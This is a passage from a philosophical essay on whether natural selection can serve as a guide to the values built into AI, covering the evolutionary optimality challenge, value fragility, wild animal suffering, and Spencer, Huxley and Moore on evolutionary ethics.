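Selection has detectably conserved only a small part of the human genome. Hledík and colleagues give an upper figure of 15 per cent and cite a 2014 paper that estimated 8.2 per cent. The lower figure corresponds to about 254 million base pairs, or 64 megabytes at two bits per base pair. This is only a rough guide to the information the genome holds. The conserved regions probably hold less than 64 megabytes, because several different sequences can often do the same job, but the rest of the genome could hold a considerable amount in total, at sites where selection is too weak to detect individually.

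The same megabytes also specify the rest of the body, so the part that concerns human values must be smaller. Even the whole sequence would not give a designer those values, because the expression of a gene depends on other genes and on conditions inside and outside the organism, as *Life as a Categorical Information-Handling System* (2026) explains. People develop particular wants only after growing in a womb and then among other people. The calculation also leaves out customs, which people pass on by teaching and imitation.

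### What the information is about

Bits measure how much selection narrowed the possible outcomes, not whether those outcomes are good. A wasp larva's habit of eating live caterpillars holds as much information as a mother's attachment to her child if selection narrowed the possibilities equally in both cases.

Biologists usually say this information is about the environment. According to *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory*, the geneticist Motoo Kimura was one of the first to treat selection as a way of obtaining it. *Cells as the first data scientists* describes living things as learning systems that record information about their surroundings and use it to survive. The taste for sugar fits this description.

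But the record covers only features of past environments that affected reproduction, so an old elephant's body contains no information about how to die painlessly.

Someone who knows that a trait helped our ancestors reproduce needs a further premise to conclude that it is worth keeping. One possible premise is that what helped our ancestors reproduce is usually good for us. This holds for good eyesight and a strong heart, but it is doubtful for sexual jealousy, status envy, and the tendency to take every gain for granted soon after getting it. These may all have helped our ancestors reproduce while making them unhappy, so the premise needs checking one trait at a time.

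### Why have we not evolved that already?

Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, propose a way to do the checking. They were writing about using drugs and genetic changes to improve healthy people. Medicine often fails even to repair the body, so it seems rash to expect to improve one that already works. They therefore ask anyone who proposes an improvement why, if it is such a good idea, we have not already evolved to be that way. They call this the "evolutionary optimality challenge". They compare evolution to a great engineer and look for specific reasons why a much worse engineer might still improve on its work. They accept three kinds of reason, which are that the trade-offs have changed, that what we value differs from what increases fitness, or that evolution could not reach the improvement.

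The human brain is an example of a changed trade-off. It makes up 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, and in newborns it accounts for 60 per cent of metabolism. A brain that used more energy could have been fatal to a forager short of food, and a baby with a larger head might not have survived birth. Food is now plentiful in rich countries, and surgeons can deliver babies by caesarean section. So a treatment that slightly prolonged brain growth in infancy could help today even though it would have done harm on the savanna. Bostrom and Sandberg are more cautious about drugs that keep people awake. Sleep has poorly understood functions besides saving energy, so it is unclear whether plentiful food changes the trade-off enough to make such drugs beneficial.

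Their example of a conflict between fitness and our values is a drug that makes people more compassionate. The body could presumably have evolved to make a similar substance, so extra compassion probably lowered our ancestors' fitness. A very compassionate person cannot credibly threaten savage revenge. She may spare enemies who later return and win, and she helps people who will never repay her. But many of us would welcome these effects, and we can want more compassion even though we understand why selection did not favour it.

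The sickle-cell gene illustrates the limits on what evolution can reach. People with one copy resist malaria better than people with none, but people with two copies have an anaemia that can be fatal. Where malaria is common, it would be best for everyone to have exactly one copy. But each parent passes on one of their two versions of the gene at random, so when two people with one copy each have children, on average a quarter of the children get two copies and another quarter get none. Even if everyone in a population had exactly one copy, about half of their children would not. Doctors could keep everyone at one copy by genetic screening, or use a drug to give people the same protection without the gene.

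Evolution can also be too slow. A mutation that raises fitness by 0.1 per cent takes about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to spread from one in 10,000 people to half the population. A beneficial gene may therefore be rare only because it is recent.

Bostrom and Sandberg advise great caution when none of these answers seems to apply. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) mentions the "Doogie" mice, which researchers engineered to have better memories but which also turned out to be more sensitive to pain. The paper compares its advice to G. K. Chesterton's remark that a reformer who sees no use for a fence across a road should find out why it is there before clearing it away.

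The philosophers Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan criticised the heuristic in 2011 for assuming that evolution produces optimal designs. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the heuristic is meant to find the ways in which evolution is *not* optimal, and that overrating evolution will only cause too many false alarms. This answers the criticism well, but the heuristic could also miss real dangers. It is easy to invent a plausible story about life on the savanna, and a false story could make a harmful change look safe. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the heuristic can't replace clinical trials.

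The heuristic treats evolution as a source of information rather than a standard of value, since a difference between our values and fitness can justify changing an evolved trait. A designer could use it to decide which human traits to give an AI, but it would be a weaker guide there. Removing jealousy from a human brain might damage something else that depends on the same circuits, whereas a machine built without jealousy need not have those circuits at all.

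### Value is fragile

The heuristic is meant to find hidden drawbacks of changing a trait, but a change that seems obviously good can also do more harm than expected. Bostrom and Sandberg list boredom, anxiety and despair as emotions that may have helped our ancestors but now make people suffer. They conclude that a treatment that reduced some of these emotions would meet their challenge. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky uses boredom as an example of something we must not lose. He imagines a mind that has almost all human values but never gets bored of repetition. It spends the rest of time replaying a single excellent experience.

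Yudkowsky also imagines a mind that wants the feelings people most enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real. It feels as if it has made great discoveries and helped its friends, but it has done neither. A third mind makes real discoveries but has no experiences, so there is nobody to enjoy them. He is unsure whether such a mind is possible.

All three minds have nearly all human values, yet most people would probably consider their futures nearly worthless. If a future's value were a sum of many parts, as in Yudkowsky's earlier model of human drives, losing one part would remove only that part's value. In his later examples, value works more like a product, in which a single zero makes the whole result zero. He claims that more than one human value is this important, but not that all of them are.

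An intelligent mind need not dislike repetition, even though exploring is useful. Suppose a machine has 1,000 tunes and time for a million plays, and its only goal is to play the tune it rates highest as often as possible. It should try each tune once and then play the best one 999,000 more times, because exploring has no further use once it has found the best tune. People would want something new long before then. Yudkowsky thinks that our desire for novelty for its own sake is one particular mechanism that evolution happened to give us, like the other "shards of desire" he describes elsewhere.

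He concludes that a good future requires "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals", where metamorals are roughly the standards we use to revise our morals. This makes it very important to copy evolved values accurately, but it doesn't make evolution a guide to what is valuable. Suppose we discovered that a careless programmer, not natural selection, had given us our values. We would still think a mind that replayed one experience forever was a terrible waste, so we would have the same reason to pass on our desire for novelty.

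The argument also allows for a future that does not look human. Yudkowsky would be happy with a galaxy full of strange beings whose pursuits he could not understand. But he thinks such a wonderful future will come about only if something that values it works to create it. People who want values to improve also need a criterion of improvement, and the only criteria they have are in human minds.

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges disputes the related argument that the space of possible minds is enormous and hardly any of them would want what we want. Gyges compares it to the creationist argument that useful proteins could not have evolved because nearly all possible proteins are useless. Evolution modifies proteins that already work rather than picking them at random, which is why the proteins we use to see red and green are about 96 per cent similar. AI developers likewise start from existing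 systems and train them on human data, so we cannot estimate the risk by counting all the minds that could exist.

This is a good objection to the claim that an AI will almost certainly lack some crucial value, but it does not affect Yudkowsky's claim about how much we would lose if that value were missing. Gyges's point about human data also gives designers a practical way to copy evolved values, though the same data contain plenty of cruelty and prejudice.

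Differences between people are a more serious problem for the argument. If a small error in copying Ann's values could ruin the future by her standards, a perfect copy of Bob's values might ruin it too. Yudkowsky could reply that nearly everyone shares the crucial values, such as wanting new experiences and real friends, and that Ann and Bob differ only about things like how much they enjoy sugar. That may be true, but we can't tell from his thought experiments how much people's values can differ before the future is ruined.

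### Evolved accidents

Much of what evolution produced is accidental, so a critic could object that a detailed copy of human values would preserve a lot of junk. At least 85 per cent of the genome shows no detectable sign of selection. Even a harmful organ may persist because selection works in small steps. The human appendix is easily infected, but a smaller appendix is *more* prone to infection, so selection may be unable to remove it by gradually shrinking it.

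The objection succeeds against treating these details as a record of what our ancestors needed, because we can't learn that from a detail that arose by chance. Hledík and colleagues make this precise with a measure under which a feature that would come out differently each time evolution ran holds little information.

But people do not value things in proportion to how many bits they hold. Perhaps our sense of humour arose through a series of accidents and would not appear again if evolution started over. It would then hold little information of this kind, but most people would still consider a future without jokes a great loss. Accidental traits may even need more deliberate protection than traits like hunger and pain, which would probably evolve again in similar conditions.

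The critic could also argue that the details are only a means to an end. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, judged positions using a function with about 8,000 parts. Its programmers only wanted it to win games, so they could have replaced the function with another. If human values evolved as means to reproduction, perhaps we could discard them too and find better means to the same end.

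This would make sense for someone who cared only about reproduction. But humans are more like a Deep Blue that loves the 8,000 parts of its evaluation function for their own sake and doesn't care about winning. If it let its programmers replace those parts with a function that won more games, it would lose everything it cared about.

We do not have to keep every accident of evolution. Hardly anyone would miss appendicitis, and many people would gladly give up jealousy if they could still fall in love. Biologists may be able to tell a designer what jealousy did for our ancestors, but she will have to ask people whether they would miss it.

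## Do the suffering and waste of evolution count against it?

In 1860 Charles Darwin wrote to the American botanist Asa Gray that he could not see the kindly design that others saw in nature. Carlsmith quotes the passage: "There seems to me too much misery in the world." He could not believe that a good and all-powerful God had deliberately created ichneumon wasps, whose larvae feed inside living caterpillars, or had meant cats to play with mice.

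Darwin's letter was about God. Natural selection has no mind, so nobody can blame it for the caterpillars. But the same facts also support an argument against treating evolution as a source of value:

1. Natural selection works through early death, hunger, disease and predation, which cause enormous suffering.
2. Suffering is bad.
3. We should not defer to a process that works by such means when we decide what is good.

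If the suffering and waste of evolution count against it, people choosing an AI's values should not defer to it. Few people deny that suffering is bad, so the argument depends on how much suffering natural selection involves and whether that suffering is a reason to ignore what selection favours.

### Pain and waste

The biologist Richard Dawkins wrote that in the minute he took to compose one sentence, predators were eating thousands of animals alive, parasites were devouring others from within, and thousands more were dying of hunger, thirst and disease. He called the yearly total of suffering "beyond all decent contemplation". The philosopher Guy Kahane quotes this in *Was Evolution Worth It?* and adds that such suffering has continued year after year for perhaps hundreds of millions of years, since the first animal could feel.

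Some pain is useful, since an animal that has burnt itself learns to avoid fire. But selection spread the capacity for pain because it helped on average, and animals also feel pain when it does them no good. A dying animal may suffer for hours without learning anything useful. A mechanism that switched off pain only in hopeless cases would use up resources, so selection would tend to remove it. Even animals that succeed in reproducing can fare badly. The bodies of most salmon that spawn collapse soon afterwards, and the great majority of salmon die before spawning.

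Waste doesn't always involve suffering. A scallop can release two million eggs in one spawning, and nearly all of them die. If they die before they can feel anything, they don't suffer. Kahane also thinks that an early death arguably adds nothing bad to the world in itself, though it deprives the animal of any good its life would have held. The moral case against evolution therefore rests mainly on what animals feel.

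### A thousand young

In *Towards welfare biology*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1995) proposed a science to study which animals can feel, whether their lives contain more enjoyment than suffering, and how people could improve them. His answer to the second question starts from the number of offspring animals have.

If each pair of animals in a species leaves 1,000 young over its lifetime and the population stays the same size, on average two of the young survive to breed and 998 do not, or 499 failures for every success. Most of the 998 starve or are eaten. Ng found it hard to imagine that such a life contains more enjoyment than suffering. For the good to balance the bad in this species, each survivor's life would have to be 499 times as good as the average failed life is bad.

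Ng also tried to show that evolution would make the total negative. Feelings use energy, and he assumed that each extra unit of feeling uses more than the last. An animal's motivation depends on the difference between how success and failure feel. Suppose the energy a feeling uses is the square of its strength, and success and failure are equally common. With a difference of 10, one success and one failure would together use 100 units of energy if success felt like +10 and failure felt like nothing, but only 50 if success felt like +5 and failure like −5. Selection should therefore produce suffering as well as enjoyment, because using both takes less energy.

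When failure is more common, the cost of suffering has to be met more often. Let *E* be the enjoyment of a successful animal, *S* the suffering of a failing one, *C*ᴇ and *C*ꜱ the resources spent on each, and *n* the number of failures per success. Ng assumed that selection makes *E* + *S* as large as possible for a fixed total cost, *C*ᴇ + *nC*ꜱ. The solution is

*S*′(*C*ꜱ) = *nE*′(*C*ᴇ)

where the dash marks the extra feeling that one more unit of resources would produce. In our species, that unit must produce 499 times as much extra feeling in a failing animal as in a successful one. Since returns diminish, this happens only if much less goes into each failing animal, so each one suffers less than a survivor enjoys. Ng called this a kind of "God-made fairness" between species. But he thought, partly from the shape of a graph, that the number of failures would more than make up for their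 milder suffering. He named the conclusion that total suffering exceeds total enjoyment the "Buddhist Premise".

### The correction

The graph misled him. Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, showed that diminishing returns are not enough to establish the conclusion. It does follow if returns diminish so fast that even the *square* of the feeling grows ever more slowly as resources increase. Three possible curves, all with diminishing returns, give very different results for the species with 1,000 young:

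| Feeling produced by resources *C* | Suffering of one failing animal, compared with one survivor's enjoyment | Total suffering compared with total enjoyment |
|---|---|---|
| *C*^(1/4) | about 1/8 | about 63 times as much |
| *C*^(1/2) | 1/499 | equal |
| *C*^(3/4) | about 1/124,000,000 | about 1/249,000 as much |

Groff and Ng used the curve with the exponent 3/4 as their counterexample. They also examined a logarithmic curve, which they considered perhaps the most plausible because perception often works this way. People can easily tell a line of 10 centimetres from one of 11, but not a line of 100 from one of 101. Under this curve, the balance between enjoyment and suffering depends on *αM*, where *M* is the average amount of resources available per animal and *α* measures how readily resources turn into feeling. With 1,000 young, suffering exceeds enjoyment only if *αM* is above about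 1.02. Nobody knows the value of *αM* for any animal. If a larger *M* means more intense experience, animals with richer feelings may have a worse balance.

In *How much do wild animals suffer*, Groff (2019) stressed that the corrected model does not show that enjoyment predominates. But the correction removes an argument for thinking that suffering does. Many writers had relied on that argument, sometimes without realising it, because they cited several sources that all cited Ng.

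Gloor (2026), in *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*, warns against taking comfort from the correction, which can seem to imply that common kinds of suffering will evolve to be mild, just as nobody would pay for a very loud alarm that rang all day. Gloor finds this plausible for adult mayflies, which live for a day or two and have little reason to protect an injured leg. But although most baby sea turtles die young, the survivors may need their flippers for 50 to 80 years, so baby turtles benefit from pain that teaches them to avoid injury. Selection has no obvious way to keep that pain switched off until the dangerous early period is over.

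The thought also fails for hunger. Hunger makes an animal look for food, so an animal that stopped minding it because it was always hungry would starve. Other suffering persists because selection hardly acts on it, as with arthritis in animals that have finished breeding, or because the animal has no defence against the cause, as with an internal parasite. Selection does act against long-lasting bliss, since a permanently contented animal would probably stop looking for food and mates.

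These are good reasons to distrust the idea that evolution evens out suffering, but they do not restore Ng's proof. Gloor advises studying individual animals instead. Veit and Browning (2021) similarly accept that Ng's models had problems but think his call for a science of wild animal welfare was sound. In *Extending animal welfare science to include wild animals*, they would extend the methods of existing animal welfare science. Those methods are also biased, because researchers have studied pain and distress much more than happiness, as a Rethink Priorities report acknowledges.

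### Which animals feel?

All these totals depend on which animals can feel. Ng argued that consciousness takes resources to maintain, so it would have lasted only in animals that it helped to choose what to do. Frogs snap at small moving objects but may starve among insects that keep still. A goose that has begun rolling an egg back to her nest will finish the movement even if someone takes the egg away. Ng did not conclude from this seemingly mindless behaviour that geese feel nothing, because he had noticed that he himself sometimes pushed at his car's choke just after checking that it was already in.

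Ng went further and suggested that animals with flexible behaviour are conscious, though he admitted that some of his assumptions needed more study. Birds and mammals would probably qualify, but he thought it debatable whether fish, frogs and invertebrates would.

The animals with the largest broods tend to be those whose feelings are most in doubt, which is a problem for the pessimistic argument. Ng's table lists four to six eggs per clutch for a starling and up to 20,000 for a bullfrog. Kahane, however, thinks there is robust evidence that fish can feel, and that this would make the case for a negative balance nearly conclusive. It also matters when the young begin to feel. If 900 of the 1,000 in our example died as eggs, before they could feel anything, there would be 49 suffering failures for each survivor instead of 499.

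We do not know, then, whether nature contains more suffering than enjoyment. But the charge against evolution depends only on the claim that selection involves a vast amount of suffering, much of it useless to the animals that suffer. Even someone who thinks enjoyment outweighs suffering can accept that claim.

### Has humanity made up for it?

Kahane asks what would follow if the history of evolution contained more bad than good. He draws heavily on Ng, though his main reasons for supposing this are the number of early deaths and how unpleasant they are. He assumes that all or nearly all value lies in the lives of beings that can feel, and that the value of a history is the sum of the good and bad in it. On these assumptions, evolution would have produced far more bad than good by the time humans appeared.

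Humans might have begun to reduce the deficit, since they have few children and invest a great deal in each. Kahane grants, for the sake of argument, that human history has been good on the whole despite its wars and slavery. But if only pleasure and pain count, this good can't have come close to making up the deficit, because the animals that came before us vastly outnumber us.

People also have friendships, knowledge and art. Kahane calls the view that such goods are worth far more than simple pleasures "Rational Exceptionalism". In its most extreme form, any amount of these higher goods outweighs any amount of suffering. The first handprint on a cave wall would then have made up for hundreds of millions of years of agony, which Kahane finds implausible. He also argues that a screening of *La Dolce Vita* could not make a life of unremitting suffering worth living. If higher goods are merely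 worth much more than pleasure, he doubts that people have produced enough of them so far to make up for the suffering.

Some ways of weighing lives make the task harder. The philosopher Derek Parfit doubted that one person's happiness simply cancels another's misery. He suggested that a hundred very good lives might outweigh one mildly bad life. At that ratio, outweighing a quadrillion bad animal lives would take 100 quadrillion very good ones, a million times the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived. Parfit might not have accepted this use of his ratio, since he was writing about people and many animals' lives were very short.

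The future could make the total better or worse. Our descendants might flourish for millions of years and treat other animals well, or they might expand factory farming. Kahane concludes that nobody can say whether the history of life on Earth will turn out to be good overall.

This total depends on what animals feel, which is uncertain. If fish feel very little, or if Groff and Ng's more optimistic curve is right, suffering may never have outweighed enjoyment.

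### A necessary evil

Even if the good outweighed the bad overall, that would not show that the suffering had been worth it, because the same good might have been possible without it. Kahane therefore compares what happened with realistic alternatives. He leaves out unrealistic ones because we regret narrowly missing a train but do not usually regret being unable to fly.

It is hard to find a change to the past that would have been better for the animals that actually lived. If a herd of gazelles had been spared a severe drought, they would have mated at different times and with different partners, so later generations would have been different gazelles. The change could have benefited only the animals alive at the time. It would also have harmed others, because lions go hungry when gazelles escape, and a thriving herd grows until food runs short again.

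We could instead imagine a history in which different animals suffered less, such as one where no asteroid killed the dinosaurs. But mammals might then never have produced a species capable of science or friendship, and the loss of everything such a species might achieve could outweigh the reduction in suffering. A history with more suffering might even have produced a better species than ours.

The remaining alternative is a world in which no animal ever felt anything, which would contain no suffering but, on Kahane's assumptions, nothing good either. He provisionally rejects it as long as there is a decent chance that things will turn out well overall. Since evolution was the only realistic route to minds of any kind, he regards the suffering it involved as a necessary evil. From an impartial standpoint, we should perhaps wish that a nicer and cleverer species had evolved in our place.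 But Kahane thinks we are allowed to prefer the history that led to us, just as we need not regret that our parents didn't have better children instead of us.

Kahane himself raises the disturbing objection that few people would accept a thousand-year Reich that murdered billions, even if a glorious future depended on it. It is therefore unclear why they should accept the suffering of quadrillions of animals. He admits that he struggles with this, but finds it helps that most of the suffering fell within very brief lives. Similarly, people do not conclude from high infant mortality that human history was not worth it.

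His argument is about the attitude we should take to a past we can't change. He says explicitly that the argument would not have made it permissible to cause that past on purpose. It also holds only if nothing good could have come about any other way. People can now produce good things by planning, breeding, teaching and building, so they can't excuse new suffering on the ground that there was once no alternative to evolution.

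### Rolston's defence of nature

The American environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston III defended natural processes more positively. In *Environmental Ethics* (1988) and the essay *Disvalues in Nature* (1992), he argued that we should judge nature as a whole system rather than one animal at a time. The wasp benefits from what the caterpillar loses. Predators have shaped the speed and alertness of deer, and pain protects animals from injury. Over long periods, the system has turned such losses into an immense variety of living things. Rolston held that the system has its own value, separate from that of any single product, because it keeps producing valuable things.

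Rolston accepted the practical consequences of his view. When an eye infection blinded bighorn sheep in Yellowstone in the early 1980s, park staff let the disease run its course, and many of the sheep starved or fell to their deaths. He defended the decision because the survivors would pass on whatever resistance they had, and because he thought people owe wild animals respect for their wildness, which differs from the care they owe pets or each other.

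A critic can accept that the wasp gains and still object that the caterpillar gets nothing in return. This is Parfit's worry about balancing one life against another, and it also applies to the blinded sheep. Their deaths may have benefited later sheep, but the sheep that fell got none of the benefit.

Ng's work suggests another reply, that much of the waste may be unnecessary for maintaining the living world. In the Lotka–Volterra model, a standard set of equations for competing species, populations settle at sizes that depend on resources and starting numbers, but not on how fast each species can breed. Lower birth rates could therefore leave the same number of animals alive with far fewer dying young. Ng did not recommend trying this soon, because tampering with ecosystems is dangerous and nobody knows enough.

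Rolston's defenders could answer that fewer deaths would also mean weaker selection, so deer would gradually become slower and sheep less resistant to disease. That may be true, but deer need their speed mainly to escape wolves, so preserving that speed is a weak reason for wanting wolves to keep chasing them.

Rolston's view also gives selection less support than it seems to. He valued variety, complexity and beauty, which selection often produces, but selection also produces tapeworms, whose ancestors lost their guts when they no longer needed them. Someone who admires deer more than tapeworms is judging them by something other than fitness, since both are good at leaving descendants.

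### Does a cruel process give bad advice?

In 1854 the doctor John Snow mapped cholera deaths in part of London and traced the outbreak to a water pump in Broad Street. The deaths were terrible, but they were also his evidence. The victims' suffering did not make the map less accurate, though improving the map would not have justified starting another outbreak.

Evolution is in a similar position when we treat it as a record. If many generations of animals died because they lacked some trait, their deaths are part of the reason we can learn something from the trait about the conditions they lived in. The suffering is no reason to doubt this information. The premise that we should never defer to a process that works by cruel means is too broad if deferring includes learning from it.

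The cruelty of evolution also doesn't show that evolved values are bad. In another essay, Carlsmith describes niceness as giving weight to what others want, even when we want something different. Evolution and social life favoured it under some conditions, which helps explain why people now value it for its own sake. The same history also left people with less attractive traits. In *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, Pearce describes the feeling that the world centres on oneself as a delusion that selection strongly favoured. He expects a sufficiently capable mind to overcome it by understanding everyone else's experience as well as its own. A commenter replied that this assumes an AI would understand others as humans do, by reusing the machinery it uses to understand itself. Whoever is right about AI, niceness and self-centredness have the same origin, so we cannot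 judge either by the process that produced it.

The suffering does count against evolution as a standard, as one of Ng's examples shows. Suppose an animal that survives has a lifetime welfare of +2 and one that dies young has −1. One type of animal bears ten young, of which three survive, so their total welfare is 6 − 7 = −1. Another type bears five young, of which two survive, so their total is 4 − 3 = +1. Each generation, the miserable type triples in number while the happier type only doubles. If the two types start out equally common and keep growing at these rates, the miserable type will be about 58 times as common after ten generations.

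Someone who thinks that whatever selection favours is good must call this an improvement. They could defend that conclusion, or reply that selection also gave us our horror of suffering, which raises the wider question of whether we should trust any evolved value. But anyone confident that suffering is bad has a reason to reject selection as the standard of what is good.

The suffering and waste also count against letting selection continue as it has so far. But selection can work without pain or early death, because it requires only heritable differences in number of offspring. It would still operate in a population where everyone lived comfortably to old age, if some people inherited a tendency to have three children rather than two. People who want evolution to go on producing new values could argue for this gentler kind of selection.

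They would also have to explain what would keep the competition gentle. In Ng's example, the animals with better lives become less common because they have fewer surviving young, and nothing in selection prevents that. A limit on breeding might, but whoever set the limit would be using a value that did not come from the competition.

### "Deep atheism"

Carlsmith uses "deep atheism" to mean a fundamental mistrust of Nature, which he finds especially in Yudkowsky's writing. A deep atheist shares the shallow atheist's belief that there is no good God, and also refuses to assume that Nature, tradition or intelligence will be good in God's place.

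Part of the argument is that without God, we lose a reason to expect, before looking at any evidence, that existing things are good. If a good God had made the world, we could expect even parasitic wasps to serve some good purpose we had not yet understood. Carlsmith compares goodness to a sandcastle, which is very unlikely to appear when someone shakes a box of sand. The deep atheist therefore expects Nature to be indifferent to us rather than evil.

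This expectation depends on what we value. Someone who thinks goodness is just the absence of suffering should start out optimistic, because most arrangements of sand contain no suffering, but they would change their mind after learning about the wasps.

Carlsmith does not think that our initial assumptions should matter for long. Most people are not called Joe, but we believe that he is as soon as he introduces himself. In the same way, evidence can quickly justify trust in a parent, an institution or a natural process. Mistrust also has drawbacks, because checking everything takes effort, and a child who overrules a parent will often do worse than one who listens, even though parents make mistakes.

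On this approach, evolution is a reliable guide to some things and not others. Selection has produced so many working parts in the eye that an unfamiliar one probably does something useful. But old elephants starve, so we can't have the same confidence in what happens to animals after they stop breeding. Selection also helped make people kind, but that is mostly evidence about creatures who needed one another's help. It is much weaker evidence of how a very powerful AI would treat people whose help it didn't need.

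## Can good be defined as what survives selection?

Someone who defines "good" as whatever survives selection need not be troubled by the suffering in nature, because suffering is then bad only if it makes survival less likely. The dispute over such definitions began with Herbert Spencer, a Victorian philosopher who thought evolution showed which conduct is better. Many of the arguments apply almost unchanged to Stefan Pernar's proposal for a friendly AI.

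### Spencer's ladder of conduct

Spencer started from ordinary uses of the word "good". A good knife cuts well, and a bad umbrella lets in the rain. In the same way, he argued, good conduct is well adjusted to its ends, which are staying alive, raising offspring and helping other people to do the same. Animals became better at pursuing these ends as they evolved. Simple sea creatures release their eggs and leave them, some fish guard theirs, and birds also feed their chicks. Spencer measured how much life an animal has by multiplying how long it lives by the "breadth" of its life, or how much it does. An oyster may outlive a cuttlefish, but the cuttlefish does far more in the time it has.

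Even a hawk's conduct is imperfect by this measure, since it can feed its young only by killing other birds. Spencer thought conduct would reach its highest form in permanently peaceful societies, where people help one another and achieve their ends without getting in each other's way. He concluded that we call conduct "good" when it is more evolved and "bad" when it is less evolved.

Spencer's doctrine is gentler than the phrase he coined, "survival of the fittest", suggests. It also needs a premise that does not come from biology. Spencer admitted that we can call life-preserving acts good only if life is worth living, which he took to mean that it brings more pleasant than unpleasant feeling.

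### Huxley against the cosmic process

The biologist T. H. Huxley was Darwin's most famous defender, so his 1893 Romanes Lecture came as a surprise. The philosopher Andrew Seth wrote that year in *Man's Place in the Cosmos* that the lecture's conclusion seemed "something like a palinode", or retraction.

In his lecture *Evolution and Ethics*, Huxley accepted that our moral feelings had evolved. But our immoral feelings had evolved too, and "the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist." Biologists might explain how both arose, but the explanation would give us no new reason to prefer one to the other. Similarly, Huxley argued, understanding how our aesthetic sense evolved would not make a beautiful thing look more or less beautiful.

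He also blamed the word "fittest", which suggests "best", but which organisms are fittest depends on conditions. If the northern hemisphere cooled, the fittest plants might be lichens and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red. If it grew hot enough, only jungle species might survive along the Thames. If good were defined as what survives, a change in climate would change what is good.

Huxley concluded that societies improve by resisting the "cosmic process" of competition and replacing it with an ethical process meant to make as many people as possible fit to survive.

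Critics of T. H. Huxley's lecture *Evolution and Ethics* asked what people were supposed to resist evolution with. Leslie Stephen, replying within months in *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence*, feared that in a contest between humanity and the cosmos, humanity "may get the worst of it". John Dewey responded to the lecture in an 1898 essay of the same name, arguing that a gardener who keeps out weeds is using some parts of nature against others, not fighting nature as a whole. He also thought that "fit" should mean fit for all the conditions people live in, including their laws, habits and ideals, so a thief may well be less fit than a philanthropist.

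Dewey's reply is a good argument against the idea that evolution and ethics must always conflict. It gives less support to the idea that fitness is the measure of good, because it depends on society rewarding good conduct. In a slave society, someone who hid runaways could easily be less fit than someone who hunted them. To say that such a society ought to change, we need a standard other than success within it.

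### Moore's open question

G. E. Moore gave the best-known criticism of evolutionary ethics in the chapter *Naturalistic Ethics* of *Principia Ethica* (1903). Spencer had argued that some kinds of conduct are more evolved than others, and then claimed that these had gained "ethical sanction". Moore objected that Spencer had left out the most important step, which was to show that more evolved conduct is better. The survival of the fittest, Moore wrote, means only the survival of the fittest to survive. Some of his contemporaries thought that "higher" races were outlasting "lower" ones such as Native Americans, which Moore restated as "We can kill them more easily than they can kill us."

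He suspected that Spencer really believed that pleasure is the only good and that evolution shows us where to find it. But this view doesn't make more evolved conduct better either, even if life is pleasant on the whole. Suppose one world has 100 people, each with a surplus of 1 unit of pleasure over pain, and another has 10 people, each with a surplus of 20. The first world contains more life, but the second contains twice as much net pleasure, so someone who cares only about pleasure must prefer the second. Spencer seemed to think that more life is better as long as there is some surplus, so he was still counting evolution as valuable in itself.

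Moore's more general argument comes in an earlier chapter, *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*. Whatever definition of "good" someone offers, we can sensibly ask whether the thing so defined is good. If "good" meant "what we desire to desire", then asking whether it is good to desire to desire something would mean asking whether we desire to desire to desire to desire it, and that doesn't seem to be what we are asking. Likewise, we can sensibly ask whether a custom that outlasted its rivals is good. If "good" meant "having survived selection", we would only be asking whether a custom that survived had survived. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, Henry Sidgwick had already used a version of the argument against Spencer, but only in passing.

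According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers still build on the open-question argument, while others dismiss it as a crude fallacy. One objection is that a correct definition can be informative. A child may know what a circle is and still wonder whether every point on it is the same distance from the centre. Another objection is that two words can refer to the same thing even if nobody can tell this from their meanings. In 1700 it would have made sense to ask whether water was a compound of hydrogen and oxygen, even though it is one. Shackel (2021) reconstructs the argument in a way that better withstands some of the standard objections.

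We could discover that good is survival, as chemists discovered the composition of water, only if we had similar evidence. The composition of water explained a great deal about the stuff in rivers and kettles, but survival fits badly with what we call good. The smallpox virus thrived for thousands of years, until vaccination drove it out of the human population in the 1970s. If good is what survives, smallpox was good until then, and eradicating it was an improvement only because the attempt succeeded.

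Moore thought evolution could be of some use to ethics. He allowed that living things may have become better on the whole, or that being more evolved may be a reliable sign of being better. But we could find out only by first working out what is good, and then we would hardly need evolution as a guide to it. Evolutionary theory can also show us what it is possible to achieve and how, a use Moore accepted but considered modest. He added that natural selection is a law but progress is not, because under different conditions natural selection would lead to decline, or to human extinction.

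### A modern defence

Few modern defenders of evolutionary ethics define good as survival. In 1986 the historian of science Robert Richards argued instead that evolution has made human beings who are moved to act for the good of their community. He held that acting for the good of the community is what we mean by acting morally, and concluded that people ought to do it.

Richards had two replies to the charge of deriving an "ought" from an "is". One was that every moral theory eventually rests on judgements people already accept, so an evolutionary theory is no worse off than its rivals. The other was that facts can sometimes support an "ought". He argued that if evolution has built a creature to be altruistic, altruistic acts ought to follow, just as thunder ought to follow when lightning has struck nearby.

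The reply about rival theories is fair, but the one about thunder isn't convincing. When thunder fails to come, our prediction was wrong, but the sky isn't at fault. A selfish person is supposed to be at fault, so this is a different kind of "ought". The argument also depends mostly on the premise about what we mean by "morally". Evolution gave people aggression as well as altruism, and Richards counts only altruism as moral because that is how we use the word. His argument therefore uses evolution to explain why people care about morality, but relies on something else to decide which evolved tendencies are moral.

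Moore's view has a difficulty too, since he had to explain how we know what is good if we can't learn it from science. According to Nuccetelli's *Moral Knowledge*, Moore thought we know it much as we know necessary truths in mathematics, without any special moral sense. Those who find this mysterious have a reason to look for a basis for ethics in the natural world, but they could choose pleasure, or what people would want if they were better informed, rather than survival.

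### Pernar's "Benevolence"

In *Benevolence*, Pernar wanted a definition of goodness that would hold for everyone, and he proposed to base it on natural selection. People want incompatible improvements to the world they share, and he feared that they would use powerful AI to continue their old conflicts.

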